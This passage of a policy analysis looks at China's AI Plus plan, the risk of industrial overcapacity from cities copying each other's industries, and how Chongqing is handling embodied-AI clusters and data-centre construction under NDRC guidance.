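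Some AI Plus tasks mainly require buying things, while others require organisations to change how they work. People can buy AI phones quickly, much as a power company can add solar capacity by buying cheap panels and finding land for them, and the number of phones may well exceed what the plan's wording suggests. Reorganising a factory or a hospital around AI is more like moving research into companies, which requires changes at universities, state laboratories and firms, and it may still be unfinished in 2031.

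Solar power's success also created a problem. Chinese manufacturers can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, more than the country installed in five years. In 2025 the government had to step in against "disorderly and irrational" competition among makers of solar equipment, electric cars and batteries, according to the NDRC.

### Copying and surplus data centres

AI could produce a similar surplus if every city supports the same industries. Fang and colleagues found that city governments tend to follow higher levels of government in choosing industries, and did so more after 2013, as power moved back to the central government. Cities' choices also became more alike. Copying the industries of pioneering cities was often ineffective or harmful. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, firms in the cities that followed had lower revenues,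 profits and productivity, and governments there were less likely to adapt policies to local conditions.

Chongqing's municipal government names 14 districts and development zones where it will support clusters of embodied AI companies. Some of these places may specialise in motors or sensors and supply the others, but they could also end up competing for the same few robot makers by offering cheap land and tax breaks.

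Data centres are the clearest case of copying so far. Local governments had built too many in the wrong places before the plan, and Beijing responded by calling for "orderly construction" and a national network to put idle chips to use. The NDRC's programme for 2026 adds broader controls. The government would publish a list of what local officials may and may not offer investors, set rules for tax breaks and subsidies, and monitor capacity in important industries. But the programme also encourages emerging industries to keep a "moderate" surplus of capacity to promote competition and innovation, which a mayor could cite to justify another data centre.

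Chongqing is trying to follow both instructions. It will check the energy use of new data centres more strictly, require them to get over 80% of their power from green sources, and upgrade small, old centres. It also intends to build computing power "moderately" ahead of demand and encourages clusters of 10,000 chips. Its vouchers may help fill the new capacity, but subsidising customers makes it harder to tell how much computing the city needs. The city's 13 indicators include a target for available computing power in 2030, but none for how much of it is used.
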